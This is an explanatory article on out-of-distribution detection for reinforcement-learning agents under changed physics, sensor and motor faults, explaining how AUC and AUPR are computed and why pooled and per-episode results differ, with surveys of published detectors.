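# Detecting changed environment dynamics in reinforcement-learning agents, and how to read the AUC results

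## What does it mean for an agent's environment to have changed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots, vehicles and industrial plant, and they often train the agent in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. The trained agent may then face conditions that the simulator did not reproduce, such as a heavier load, a worn joint or stronger wind. An ordinary agent keeps issuing actions even when the situation is unfamiliar. Researchers therefore build detectors, separate programs that monitor the agent's observations and actions and give each time step a score, which is higher when the step looks less like training. They usually summarise the quality of those scores with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen step from the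 changed environment scores higher than a randomly chosen step from the familiar one. What an AUC can establish depends on what the researchers counted as a change, which differs between studies.

### A cart, a pole and a decision process

In CartPole, a standard practice problem, the agent balances a pole hinged to a cart on a track. At each time step the agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. It then pushes the cart left or right, and earns a point for every step the pole stays up. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the pole nearly upright and ends when the pole falls or time runs out.

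The *state* is the actual condition of the cart and pole at a given step, and the *observation* is what the agent receives about it. The *action* is the push the agent applies, and the *reward* is the point it earns. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action from the observation. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward, and detector studies normally freeze it once training ends. In CartPole, the observation matches the state when the sensors are healthy, so papers often use the two words interchangeably, but a faulty sensor makes the observation differ from the state.

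The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. In *Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues (2021) write it as a tuple (S, A, R, P, μ₀): the possible states, the possible actions, the reward function, the transition function and the distribution of starting states. The transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the environment's dynamics, gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Haider and colleagues proposed using the tuple to sort hazards. For a vehicle in a warehouse, they traced each hazard on their list to one or two components. An unusual starting position, for instance, changes μ₀ but not P.

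The pole's mass could change after training. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a pole of mass 0.1 and then deployed them with masses from 0.01 to 1.0. The possible states and actions stay the same, and the mass is not one of the four observed numbers, but P changes. For example, a cart might be at rest under a motionless, upright pole when it is pushed once to the right. With the simulator's usual settings, the equations of motion give the cart a velocity of 0.195 after one step and set the pole tipping backwards at a rate of 0.293. With a pole ten times heavier, the same push gives 0.160 and 0.240. "Changed dynamics" means only that the same state and action lead to a different next state.

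### Faults in the sensors, the physics and the motors

An agent's observations can also be corrupted while the physics stay the same. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built one of the first sets of test problems in this area, with two kinds of fault. Sensor faults corrupt the observation before it reaches the policy, by adding random noise, holding a sensor at zero, multiplying a reading by a constant, or adding an error that grows with time. Dynamics faults alter gravity, the agent's body or engines, or the wind.

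A sensor fault does not change P, but it can still change the course of an episode, because the policy acts on the bad readings and pushes the cart to places it would not otherwise have reached. For a detector that receives only observations and actions, the sequence of readings may also no longer match the expected physics. A detector built for changed dynamics may therefore respond to a broken sensor too, and its alarm alone does not identify the cause.

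Motor faults are harder to classify. Suppose the cart's motor weakens and delivers half of every push. The policy commands a, the environment receives a/2, and the next state follows P(s′ | s, a/2). As a function of the command, this is a new transition function. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023), Haider, Roscher and colleagues argue similarly that tampering with an action before it takes effect changes the dynamics. Three of their five test faults multiply the action by a constant, add a constant to it, or add noise. Danesh and Fern had already used changes to actions as changes to the environment. In their simulators with a fixed set of actions, "wind" cancels a share of the agent's moves in one direction and strengthens moves in the other. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a framework for comparing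 detectors, instead lists actuator faults as a separate family.

Which action the detector receives matters more than how the fault is labelled. A later study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), gives its detectors only the command, because ordinary logs in a deployed system would not reveal what a jammed motor actually did. When a motor delivers half the commanded push, the resulting transition looks like altered physics. If the log held the executed push instead, every recorded transition would fit the original transition function P, and a test of the dynamics would find nothing wrong. A dynamics fault is therefore any change in how the environment responds to the agent's commands, including changes caused by weakened or jammed motors.

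### Competing definitions of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call data from the training environment in-distribution and data from a different environment out-of-distribution (OOD). They disagree about which differences count as OOD.

Haider and colleagues define OOD narrowly, as a severe perturbation of the decision process that shifts its transition function. They exclude observation noise because it hides part of the state but leaves the dynamics unchanged. They also exclude small changes, such as their "minor" faults, which alter a physical parameter or an action by 1%. They expect the policy to perform as before under these faults and the detector not to flag the change. Their "severe" faults go up to 100%. They concede that the line between minor and severe is not always clear.

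In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) object that this definition leaves no proper name for detecting sensor faults, which much of the earlier work had studied. They also object that it handles mixed cases badly, such as a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice disturbs the camera images and makes the road slippery at the same time. They call a sensor fault a "sensory anomaly" and a dynamics fault a "semantic anomaly", and they use "generalized OOD detection" for detecting either. Later work, including *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025), has adopted this distinction. The 2026 irreversibility study by Mittag and colleagues uses a very broad definition, which includes a divergence in any component of the loop between agent and environment.

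Prashant and colleagues classify OOD differently. Their environment-based OOD arises when the transition function differs from the one in training, which is close to the semantic anomaly of Nasvytis and colleagues. They also include state-based OOD, which arises when the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training, or one where the outcome of any action is highly uncertain. This can happen even if the environment hasn't changed.

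A simulated moon lander can fall unusually fast under exactly the physics it was trained on. Prashant and colleagues treat such high-velocity states as OOD because a trained policy rarely visits them, so a detector that flags the fall is correct. Under the definition of Haider and colleagues, the flag is a false alarm because the step comes from the training process. It is also a false alarm under Nasvytis and colleagues' definitions, because nothing has disturbed the observations or the dynamics. A high score on this step therefore raises the AUC under the first definition and lowers it under the other two. Prashant and colleagues' state-based definition is the wrong one to score against when the goal is to detect changed physics, because a detector could do well on it by recognising rare situations without testing the dynamics.

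### Why this differs from spotting an odd image

Detecting unfamiliar inputs has a longer history in image classification, where the classifier's answer has no effect on the next photograph. Mittag and colleagues stress in their benchmark paper that an agent's actions help to produce its later observations, so a fault at one step also affects later steps. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that drives into a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall, block the way and damage the robot, and each new situation is further from anything in training. Unlike the photographs in a test set, the steps of such an episode are not separate examples.

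The same feedback can also conceal a fault, because a good policy corrects for disturbances whatever their source. When Haider and colleagues applied severe faults to CartPole, the policy lost only about 2% of its reward. They attribute the poor performance of several detectors to the cart and pole staying in states familiar from training, even though the physics had changed.

A single observation may therefore show no sign of the change. In the worked example above, a cart moving at 0.160 under a pole tipping at 0.240 is common in training; it is wrong only as the result of that particular push from that particular state. The same problem arises with delayed sensor readings. One fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* replaces each observation with the one from up to ten steps earlier. Every delayed reading is a state that the lander really did occupy, so a detector that compares states one at a time with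 the training data cannot detect the delay. For this reason, Mittag and colleagues use the transition, the triple (s, a, s′), as the unit of analysis in their irreversibility study. Many detectors also assess transitions, using a forward model, a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

Not every published test requires this. Müller and colleagues complained in 2022 that most existing work amounted to conventional anomaly detection applied to data from an agent. In one of their examples, researchers turned the agent's observations upside down at test time. An image detector with no access to actions could plausibly catch that, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a method can detect changed dynamics.

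### Staging a fault in a simulator

Data from real faults are scarce, so researchers make their own. Five simulated tasks recur:

- CartPole: keep a hinged pole upright by moving the cart beneath it.
- LunarLander: bring a small craft down safely by firing a main engine or one of two side engines. The agent receives eight numbers, among them the craft's position, velocity and tilt.
- HalfCheetah: make a flat, two-legged robot run by driving its joints.
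- Reacher: move the tip of a robot arm to a target.
- Pusher: use a robot arm to push an object to a goal.

The procedure is much the same in all of them. Researchers train a policy, freeze it and record fault-free ("clean") episodes. They fit the detector only to these episodes. They then start new episodes and switch on a fault partway through, at a step called the onset, and usually leave it on until the end. They label steps before the onset "in-distribution" and steps after it "OOD".

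Papers differ in when they start the change. Haider and colleagues draw the onset at random in each of 100 episodes, so the two labels are about equally common on average. *OOD-RL-Bench*, by Mittag and colleagues, fixes it at step 166 of 500. The strength of the fault also matters. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that make the agent fall or crash soon after onset, reasoning that anyone can detect a crash and that a useful detector should give warning before one.

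*OOD-RL-Bench* applies motor and dynamics faults during the run, because these faults affect the agent's later states, but it adds sensor faults to the recording of a finished clean episode. The policy never acted on the corrupted readings, so the recording lacks the knock-on effects that Danesh and Fern's live sensor faults produce. Results for "sensor noise" from the two set-ups therefore refer to slightly different events.

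The labels are also crude, because they mark when the researcher turned the fault on, not when the physics began to differ noticeably. One *OOD-RL-Bench* fault strengthens gradually over 200 steps, so its first "OOD" steps are almost indistinguishable from clean ones. Another alters the lander's motion only on steps when the agent commands the main engine, but every step after onset is labelled "OOD", including those where the simulator applies its normal physics.

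The detector returns one score for each step of an episode, and an operator chooses a threshold score at which the alarm sounds. Researchers generally set the threshold using clean episodes held out of the detector's training, since in deployment they would have no examples of the fault to come. Haider and colleagues tried, among other rules, the highest score in their held-out clean data. The irreversibility study by Mittag and colleagues uses the 95th percentile of clean scores for most of its detectors, which by construction flags about one clean step in twenty. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more faulty steps.

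## How is an AUC computed from a detector's scores?

One detector may do better than another at a strict threshold and worse at a lenient one, so a comparison at a single threshold can mislead. The AUC combines the results at every possible threshold into one number between 0 and 1.

### From thresholds to a curve

Suppose a fault begins halfway through an eight-step episode. The detector scores the four clean steps before the onset 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the four OOD steps after it 4, 5, 7 and 8. If the alarm sounds at any score of 7 or more, it catches two OOD steps and flags no clean ones. If it sounds at 4 or more, it catches all four OOD steps but also flags the clean step that scored 6.

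At each setting, the *true-positive rate* is the share of OOD steps that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of clean steps that it flags. By convention, the true-positive rate goes on the vertical axis of a graph and the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*). The threshold of 7 gives the point (0, 0.5), and the threshold of 4 gives (0.25, 1).

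With a threshold above 8 the detector flags nothing, which gives the point in the bottom left corner of the graph, and with a threshold of 1 it flags everything, which gives the point in the top right corner. The line from one corner to the other through the points in between is the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, and the AUC is the area under it. In the example, the curve has a height of 0.5 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and a height of 1 over the rest, so the AUC is 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875.

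Software usually computes the area with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath. TSB-UAD's *AUC-based Evaluation*, a guide to a benchmark for anomalies in time series, describes this method for an ordered set of thresholds between 0 and 1. If there are too few thresholds, the straight lines can cut off corners of the curve and give the wrong area. For example, the eight scores above would give an area of 0.75 with thresholds of only 0, 5 and 9. Using every distinct score as a threshold avoids this error.

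### The same number from counting pairs

The AUC can also be computed by comparing pairs of scores, without drawing a curve. Pairing each of the four OOD scores with each of the four clean scores gives 16 pairs. The OOD scores 7 and 8 exceed all four clean scores. The OOD scores 4 and 5 exceed 1, 2 and 3 but not 6. The OOD score is therefore higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 14/16, which is again 0.875.

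The two methods agree because each clean score accounts for a quarter of the horizontal axis. Over that quarter, the height of the curve is the share of OOD scores that exceed the clean score. For the clean score of 6 the share is one half, and for the other three it is 1. With a tied pair counting as half, the general rule is:

AUC = (pairs in which the OOD score is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

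Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They also noted that the pair count is the Wilcoxon statistic, which statisticians already used to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. In their example, a reader rated CT images from 109 patients on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 51 abnormal and 58 normal cases make 2,958 pairs. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and an equal rating in 310, so the AUC is 0.893 when each tie counts as half. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarse five-point scale.

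Ties are rare when a detector returns a prediction error with many decimal places. They are common when a detector keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero, because many quiet steps score exactly zero. A detector that gave every step the same score would tie on every pair and have an AUC of 0.5.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying them all by 1,000, or taking the logarithm of each, does not change which score in a pair is higher, so the AUC stays the same. A high AUC therefore does not show where to set the threshold or how far OOD scores rise above clean ones.

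An AUC computed from few steps is also imprecise. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error, which is about 0.14 for the four clean and four OOD steps above. The formula assumes that cases are independent, as patients are. Consecutive steps of an episode resemble one another, so 500 steps from one run provide much less evidence than 500 patients would, and the formula would understate the standard error. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues account for this by resampling whole episodes to compute confidence intervals.

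### One, one half and below

An AUC of 1 means that every OOD score exceeds every clean score, so some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5. A detector that flags a random 30% of steps catches about 30% of the OOD steps and wrongly flags about 30% of the clean ones. The two rates also match at any other percentage, so the ROC curve is the diagonal.

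The AUC can be 0.5 even when the fault changed the scores. If the clean scores were 4 and 5 and the OOD scores were 1, 2, 7 and 8, the OOD score would be higher in exactly half the pairs. An alarm for unusually low or unusually high scores would still catch every OOD step. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it counts in a detector's favor only when OOD scores are higher.

An AUC below 0.5 means that clean steps tend to score higher than OOD steps. When Haider and colleagues applied minor faults to CartPole, all eight of the existing methods they tested had AUCs between 0.23 and 0.46. They attribute this to how each episode unfolds: the cart and pole settle briefly, then stay in a stable position. The settling phase makes up little of the training data, so detectors that look for rare data give it high scores. Most of those steps come before the onset and count as clean.

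Multiplying every score by −1 reverses the detector's ranking and turns an AUC of 0.25 into 0.75. However, a researcher needs labelled test steps to know that the ranking should be reversed. The operator of a deployed detector has no labelled examples of the coming fault, so they cannot tell which direction is right.

The right direction can also differ between faults. Haider and colleagues tested a detector based on a Gaussian mixture, a smooth estimate of how common each state was in training. On the Pusher task, it had an AUC of 0.32 for minor faults and 0.71 for severe ones. Reversing its scores would give 0.68 for the minor faults but 0.29 for the severe ones, which an operator most needs to catch.

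Choosing the direction before seeing any results is legitimate, and often necessary, because some methods return higher values for normal data. *anomaly_detection.py*, a script in Danesh's public code, therefore swaps the "normal" and "anomalous" labels for three named methods before it computes the AUC. The swap looks like a mistake for one of them, a standard outlier detector called an isolation forest. The software library returns negative scores that are lower for anomalous data, but the script has already removed the minus sign, so anomalous data score higher and need no swap. Such a mistake would make a good detector with an AUC of 0.8 look like a bad one with 0.2. It does not affect the main results of Danesh and Fern, whose scores measure the distance between predicted and actual observations and are already higher for anomalous data.

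### Averaging episodes or pooling them

Studies test many episodes and can combine them in two ways. Suppose every score in a second episode is 10 higher than in the first: 11, 12, 13 and 16 for the clean steps, and 14, 15, 17 and 18 for the OOD steps. The order within the episode is unchanged, so its AUC is also 0.875, and so is the average over the two episodes.

Pooling puts all 16 steps into one ranking. There are now eight clean scores and eight OOD scores, which make 64 pairs:

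| OOD score from | Clean score from | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| episode 1 | episode 1 | 14 of 16 |
| episode 2 | episode 2 | 14 of 16 |
| episode 2 | episode 1 | 16 of 16 |
| episode 1 | episode 2 | 0 of 16 |

The total is 44 of 64, or 0.688. The detector responded to the fault equally well in both episodes. The pooled AUC is much lower than the per-episode AUCs because half of the pairs compare steps from different episodes. With many episodes, such pairs make up nearly all of the total. If the scores in each new episode were 10 higher than in the last, the pooled AUC for K episodes would be 0.5 + 0.375/K. For 100 episodes that is 0.504, barely better than guessing, while the average of the per-episode AUCs would still be 0.875.

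Pooling can also raise the AUC. Suppose a detector's scores ignore the fault, so its AUC within each episode is 0.5. One episode has six clean steps and two OOD steps. Another has two clean steps and six OOD steps, and all its scores happen to be higher than those in the first. Of the 64 pooled pairs, 48 are in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.75. If onsets are drawn at random, coincidences like this should largely cancel out over many episodes, but may not over a few.

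The choice between the per-episode average and the pooled AUC depends on how the detector will be used. The per-episode average measures whether scores are higher after the onset than in the rest of the same episode. The pooled AUC measures how well a single ranking works across all episodes, which is closer to what an operator needs when setting one threshold for every run. If the detector first subtracts each episode's usual level from its scores, the two figures should be closer.

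A weakness of the per-episode average is that it gives every episode equal weight, even one where the fault began two steps before the end and the AUC depends on only two OOD scores. The AUC is undefined for an episode with no clean steps or no OOD steps.

Danesh and Fern label each time step, compute an AUC for each test sequence and report the mean over all sequences. They use 1,000 faulty sequences for each combination of task and fault. Mittag and colleagues also compute their figures for each episode, then report the mean and standard deviation over 20 episodes.

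Haider and colleagues appear to pool the steps from all episodes before computing the AUC. They write that they calculated all metrics "for transitions and labels from 100 episodes", and they plot a single ROC curve for each version of their detector, as pooling would produce. But some of their captions describe values "averaged over 100 episodes", which could mean that they computed an AUC for each episode and then averaged them.

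This affects at least one published comparison. Haider and colleagues tested their detector on the sensor faults that Danesh and Fern had designed, and compared its AUCs with figures copied from Danesh and Fern's paper. For CartPole, the average AUC over these faults was 0.85 for the new detector and 0.91 for the old one. If one team pooled and the other averaged, the two numbers measure different things, and part of the gap may come from the calculation. Haider and colleagues also reported that they could not reproduce the earlier results, so the comparison was already uncertain.

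### How far apart the scores must be

A simple model gives a feel for what an AUC means. Suppose clean scores follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Suppose OOD scores follow the same curve, moved up by an amount δ. Take one score at random from each group and subtract the clean score from the OOD score. The difference is also Gaussian, with mean δ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

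AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the chance that a standard Gaussian value falls below a given number. The formula gives these values:

| Shift in the mean, δ | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5σ | 0.64 |
| 1σ | 0.76 |
| 2σ | 0.92 |
| 3σ | 0.98 |

An AUC of 0.76 therefore corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation of the clean scores, and the two bell curves still overlap heavily. The table also shows that equal steps in AUC do not correspond to equal shifts in the scores. Going from 0.50 to 0.64 takes a shift of half a standard deviation, while the smaller increase from 0.92 to 0.98 takes a whole one.

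The formula also shows that an AUC can fall because the fault moves the scores less or because the clean scores vary more. A noisier simulator could therefore lower the AUC even if the fault raised the average score by as much as before.

Real scores are seldom Gaussian. Squared prediction errors, for example, cannot be negative and sometimes have a long tail of large values. Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues note in *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis* the concern that a Gaussian model may distort estimates of accuracy for such data. Pair counting avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The Gaussian formula can still apply to skewed scores if some rescaling, such as taking logarithms, turns both groups into bell curves of equal width. The rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC does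 not change.

### Precision, recall and the share of OOD steps

Many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR or AUPRC), which plots precision against recall at every threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged steps that are OOD, and *recall* is another name for the true-positive rate.

The AUPR differs from the AUC mainly in the score that a useless detector receives. If a detector's scores are unrelated to the fault, the steps it flags are a random sample of all steps, so its precision is about equal to the overall share of OOD steps at any threshold. The precision-recall curve is then flat, and the area under it is about equal to that share. In each faulty *OOD-RL-Bench* episode, the fault starts at step 166 of 500, which gives 334 OOD steps. A useless detector scored only on these episodes would have an AUPR of about 334/500, or 0.668. Its AUC would still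 be about 0.5, because the share of OOD steps doesn't affect the true-positive rate, which uses only OOD steps, or the false-positive rate, which uses only clean ones.

The eight scores from the earlier example show the same effect for a detector that works. Ranked from the highest score down, the four OOD steps have precisions of 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5. Their average, a common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.89. Now suppose that each clean score occurs three times, giving 12 clean steps instead of four. The precisions become 1, 1, 3/6 and 4/7, and the average drops to 0.77. The AUC remains 0.875 because the number of correctly ordered pairs and the total number of pairs both triple.

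An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of OOD steps. A value of 0.65 would be slightly worse than guessing on the faulty *OOD-RL-Bench* episodes, but well above guessing in a test where one step in four is OOD. When the onset is random, as in the tests by Haider and colleagues, the share also varies between episodes. Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem in their main results by comparing each step after the onset with the same time step of a clean episode. The two groups are then equal in size, so a useless detector has an AUPR of about 0.5.

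The AUPR's sensitivity to class balance is useful because precision is the fraction of alarms that are genuine. If faults are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. The AUPR reflects this and the AUC does not, but the AUPR applies only to the proportion of faulty steps in the test. Faults that fill two thirds of every test episode are far more common than any operator would expect in service, so the test will overstate the detector's precision in service.

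The AUC and AUPR both came into OOD research through work on image and text classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed standard tasks and metrics for the problem, and used a classifier's confidence in its top answer as a simple detector. They rejected plain accuracy because a detector can score well on it by always giving the more common answer. For example, a detector that always raised an alarm would be right 66.8% of the time on *OOD-RL-Bench*'s faulty episodes. Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the AUC because it requires no threshold, and added the AUPR for cases where one class is much rarer than the other.

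They also reported a random detector's score beside each result. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used scene pictures from another collection as the OOD examples. The AUC was 95%, against 50% for a random detector. With the OOD pictures as the class to detect, the AUPR was 97%, against 67% for a random detector. With the familiar pictures as that class, it was 89%, against 33%.

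In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale that they called debatable: 90–100% is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair, 60–70% poor and 50–60% a fail. They devised it for tests such as the CIFAR-10 one, where each picture is a separate example and there are no episodes. An agent's steps come in episodes, so the same detector can be "good" when researchers average its AUCs across episodes and "poor" when they pool its scores, as with the AUCs of 0.875 and 0.688 above.

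## Can unfamiliar observations or an uncertain policy reveal changed physics?

An AUC does not show what a detector's scores respond to. Many early detectors for reinforcement learning score how unusual the agent's current observation is, or how uncertain the agent's neural networks are about it. These detectors don't predict what effect an action should have, so they can detect changed physics only if the change takes the agent to states it rarely met in training, and some faults don't take it to such states.

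### Distance, density and reconstruction

The simplest detectors ignore the agent's networks and compare each new observation x with a collection of observations from clean episodes.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x lies from the average clean observation, relative to how much clean observations usually vary in that direction. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues use this version:

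z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the clean observations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The small term λI keeps the matrix inversion stable. In CartPole, a push that speeds up the cart also tips the pole backwards, so the cart's velocity and the pole's rotation rate tend to have opposite signs. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and a correlation of −0.9. With λ at zero, an observation of (1, −1) scores about 1 and an observation of (1, 1) scores 20. Both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but (1, 1) scores higher because its two values have the same sign, which is unusual in the clean observations.

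The formula describes all the clean data with a single ellipse, which can be a poor fit. A lander spends part of an episode descending and part of it resting on the ground, so the mean falls somewhere between the two, where few real observations lie. Kernel density estimation avoids this problem by placing a small bump on every clean observation xᵢ and averaging the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

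In this formula, n is the number of clean observations, d is how many numbers each contains, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. The score is −log p̂(x), so it is high where clean data are sparse. The score depends heavily on h. The method works less well as d grows, because even ordinary observations then have few close neighbours.

A nearest-neighbour detector stores the clean observations and scores x by its distance to the closest one, or to the k-th closest. It doesn't fit a distribution, but someone has to decide how many metres of position count as much as one radian of tilt. *OOD-RL-Bench* doesn't include this detector, though one of its detectors finds the clean stretch of observations nearest to a short new stretch and scores how fast the two separate.

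An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. Researchers train it on clean data and use the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version as the score, assuming it will rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. Mittag and colleagues warn that a flexible autoencoder sometimes rebuilds them well, which gives an OOD step a low score.

Any of these methods can also take a whole transition (s, a, s′) as its x, and then it tests the dynamics to some extent. With λ at zero, the Mahalanobis score for a transition is exactly the sum of two terms, one for how unusual the state and action are and one for how far s′ lies from the best linear prediction based on them. A Mahalanobis detector for transitions therefore contains a simple forward model, which a detector that receives only the observation, or the observation and the action, lacks.

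### Uncertainty about future reward

Many agents learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. The estimate can be uncertain because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the agent had too little data (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) proposed using epistemic uncertainty as an OOD score. Nasvytis and colleagues describe this line of work as the first practical method for the problem that they know of. The proposal rests on an older result that, for some kinds of model, epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data, which makes value uncertainty an indirect estimate of that density.

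Sedlmeier and colleagues estimated it in two ways. Their bootstrap networks have ten output heads, each trained on a different random subset of the data. The heads tend to give similar outputs where they had plenty of training data and different outputs elsewhere, so the variance of their outputs is used as the score. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through one network ten times, switching off a few random neurons each time, and uses the variance of the results.

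In the test, an agent learned to walk from the left half of a small grid to a goal in the right half, and the researchers then swapped the two halves. The bootstrap networks were more uncertain in the swapped layout than in the original throughout training. The dropout networks sometimes became less uncertain in the swapped layout as training went on, so no uncertainty threshold would have detected the swap reliably.

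A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), set the alarm threshold at the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. In LunarLander, the agent trained with landing pads in the upper left of the scene and then faced pads further and further to the lower right. The best bootstrap network reached an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.903 at the largest shift. Dropout's scores stayed between 0.28 and 0.48. For comparison, a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.67 if the two classes were equal in size.

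Neither study changed the physics. Every move on the grid and every engine burst had the same effect as in training. The lander's observations also included the pad's coordinates, so the change appeared directly in the detector's input, which does not include gravity or mass.

Later results also cast doubt on ensembles as a general solution. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) replaced the agent's observations with random noise, which ought to be easy to detect. Dropout and ensembles both had poor AUCs, while deep kernel learning and posterior networks did very well. The uncertainty of these last two methods provably rises for inputs far from the training data, whereas an ensemble's members can all be wrong in the same way.

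### Signals from the policy

Value uncertainty is of no use for an agent that has no suitable value function. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, turned to the policy itself, which in many agents gives a probability π(a | s) for each action. The score is the entropy of these probabilities:

H(π(s)) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

A CartPole policy that pushes right with probability 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06, while one evenly split between left and right has an entropy of 0.69. The hypothesis is that training lowers entropy in the states the policy visits and leaves it high elsewhere.

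The test used CoinRun, a platform game that generates new levels on demand. Agents trained on four levels, and screens from newly generated levels counted as OOD. Across the eight agents that mastered the game, the fully trained policy had a median AUC of 0.63, slightly below an autoencoder's 0.65. A copy of the policy saved after its first update did better, at 0.74. The researchers suggest that early training produces general image features, which later training replaces with features that matter for playing well. That may be right, but the result counts against the original hypothesis, because after one update a policy has hardly begun to favor some actions over others.

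Entropy is an unreliable guide to novelty for other reasons too. When the pole is upright and still, a push to either side may be equally good, so entropy can be high in one of the most familiar states. Entropy can also be low in an unfamiliar state. Charpentier and colleagues point out that policies built from standard networks are provably overconfident for extreme inputs.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took their signal from one layer deeper. They recorded f(s), the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer, and fitted a separate mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c to the states in which the policy chose each action c. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of these groups:

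M(s) = min_c (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

If the features are Gaussian, the threshold can be calculated from statistical theory. The researchers reduced the features to 50 numbers and flagged any score above 67.5, which about 5% of clean states should exceed.

The tests used six Atari games with random noise, deliberately misleading noise and frames from other games. Half of the test states were abnormal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When frames from Asterix appeared in Breakout, the detector was right 50.4% of the time. A robust version, which estimates each mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered part of the data, was right 90.6% of the time. Both versions did no better than guessing when frames from Space Invaders appeared in Asterix, with accuracies of 49.4% and 46.4%. These accuracies are measured at a single threshold, so a figure near 50% may reflect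 a threshold that was too high rather than a poor ranking. The tests again did not change the rules of any game. They show that policy features can reveal corrupted or foreign images, which is a different task from detecting weaker gravity.

### An early benchmark with altered physics

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) did change the physics in two of their three environments. In CartPole, they varied gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length and the force of each push, from a tenth of the normal value to ten times it. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a rod upright and hold it there, they varied gravity, the rod's mass and length, and the limits on speed and torque, from a twentieth of the normal value to twenty times it. In the video game Pong, they left the game unchanged and corrupted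 the images with motion blur, coarse pixels or one of two kinds of noise.

They compared three ways of measuring an agent's uncertainty: dropout, ensembles and DropConnect, a relative of dropout that switches off connections instead of neurons. Each score is the spread of repeated predictions. The paper's main results give the best AUC from five trials, while its appendix also gives the mean:

| Task and change | Method | Best trial | Mean of five |
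|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 4 times longer | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| CartPole, pole 4 times longer | DropConnect | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| CartPole, pushes 4 times weaker | Dropout | 0.780 | 0.712 |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times stronger | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Pendulum, rod 10 times shorter | Ensemble | 0.619 | about 0.60 |

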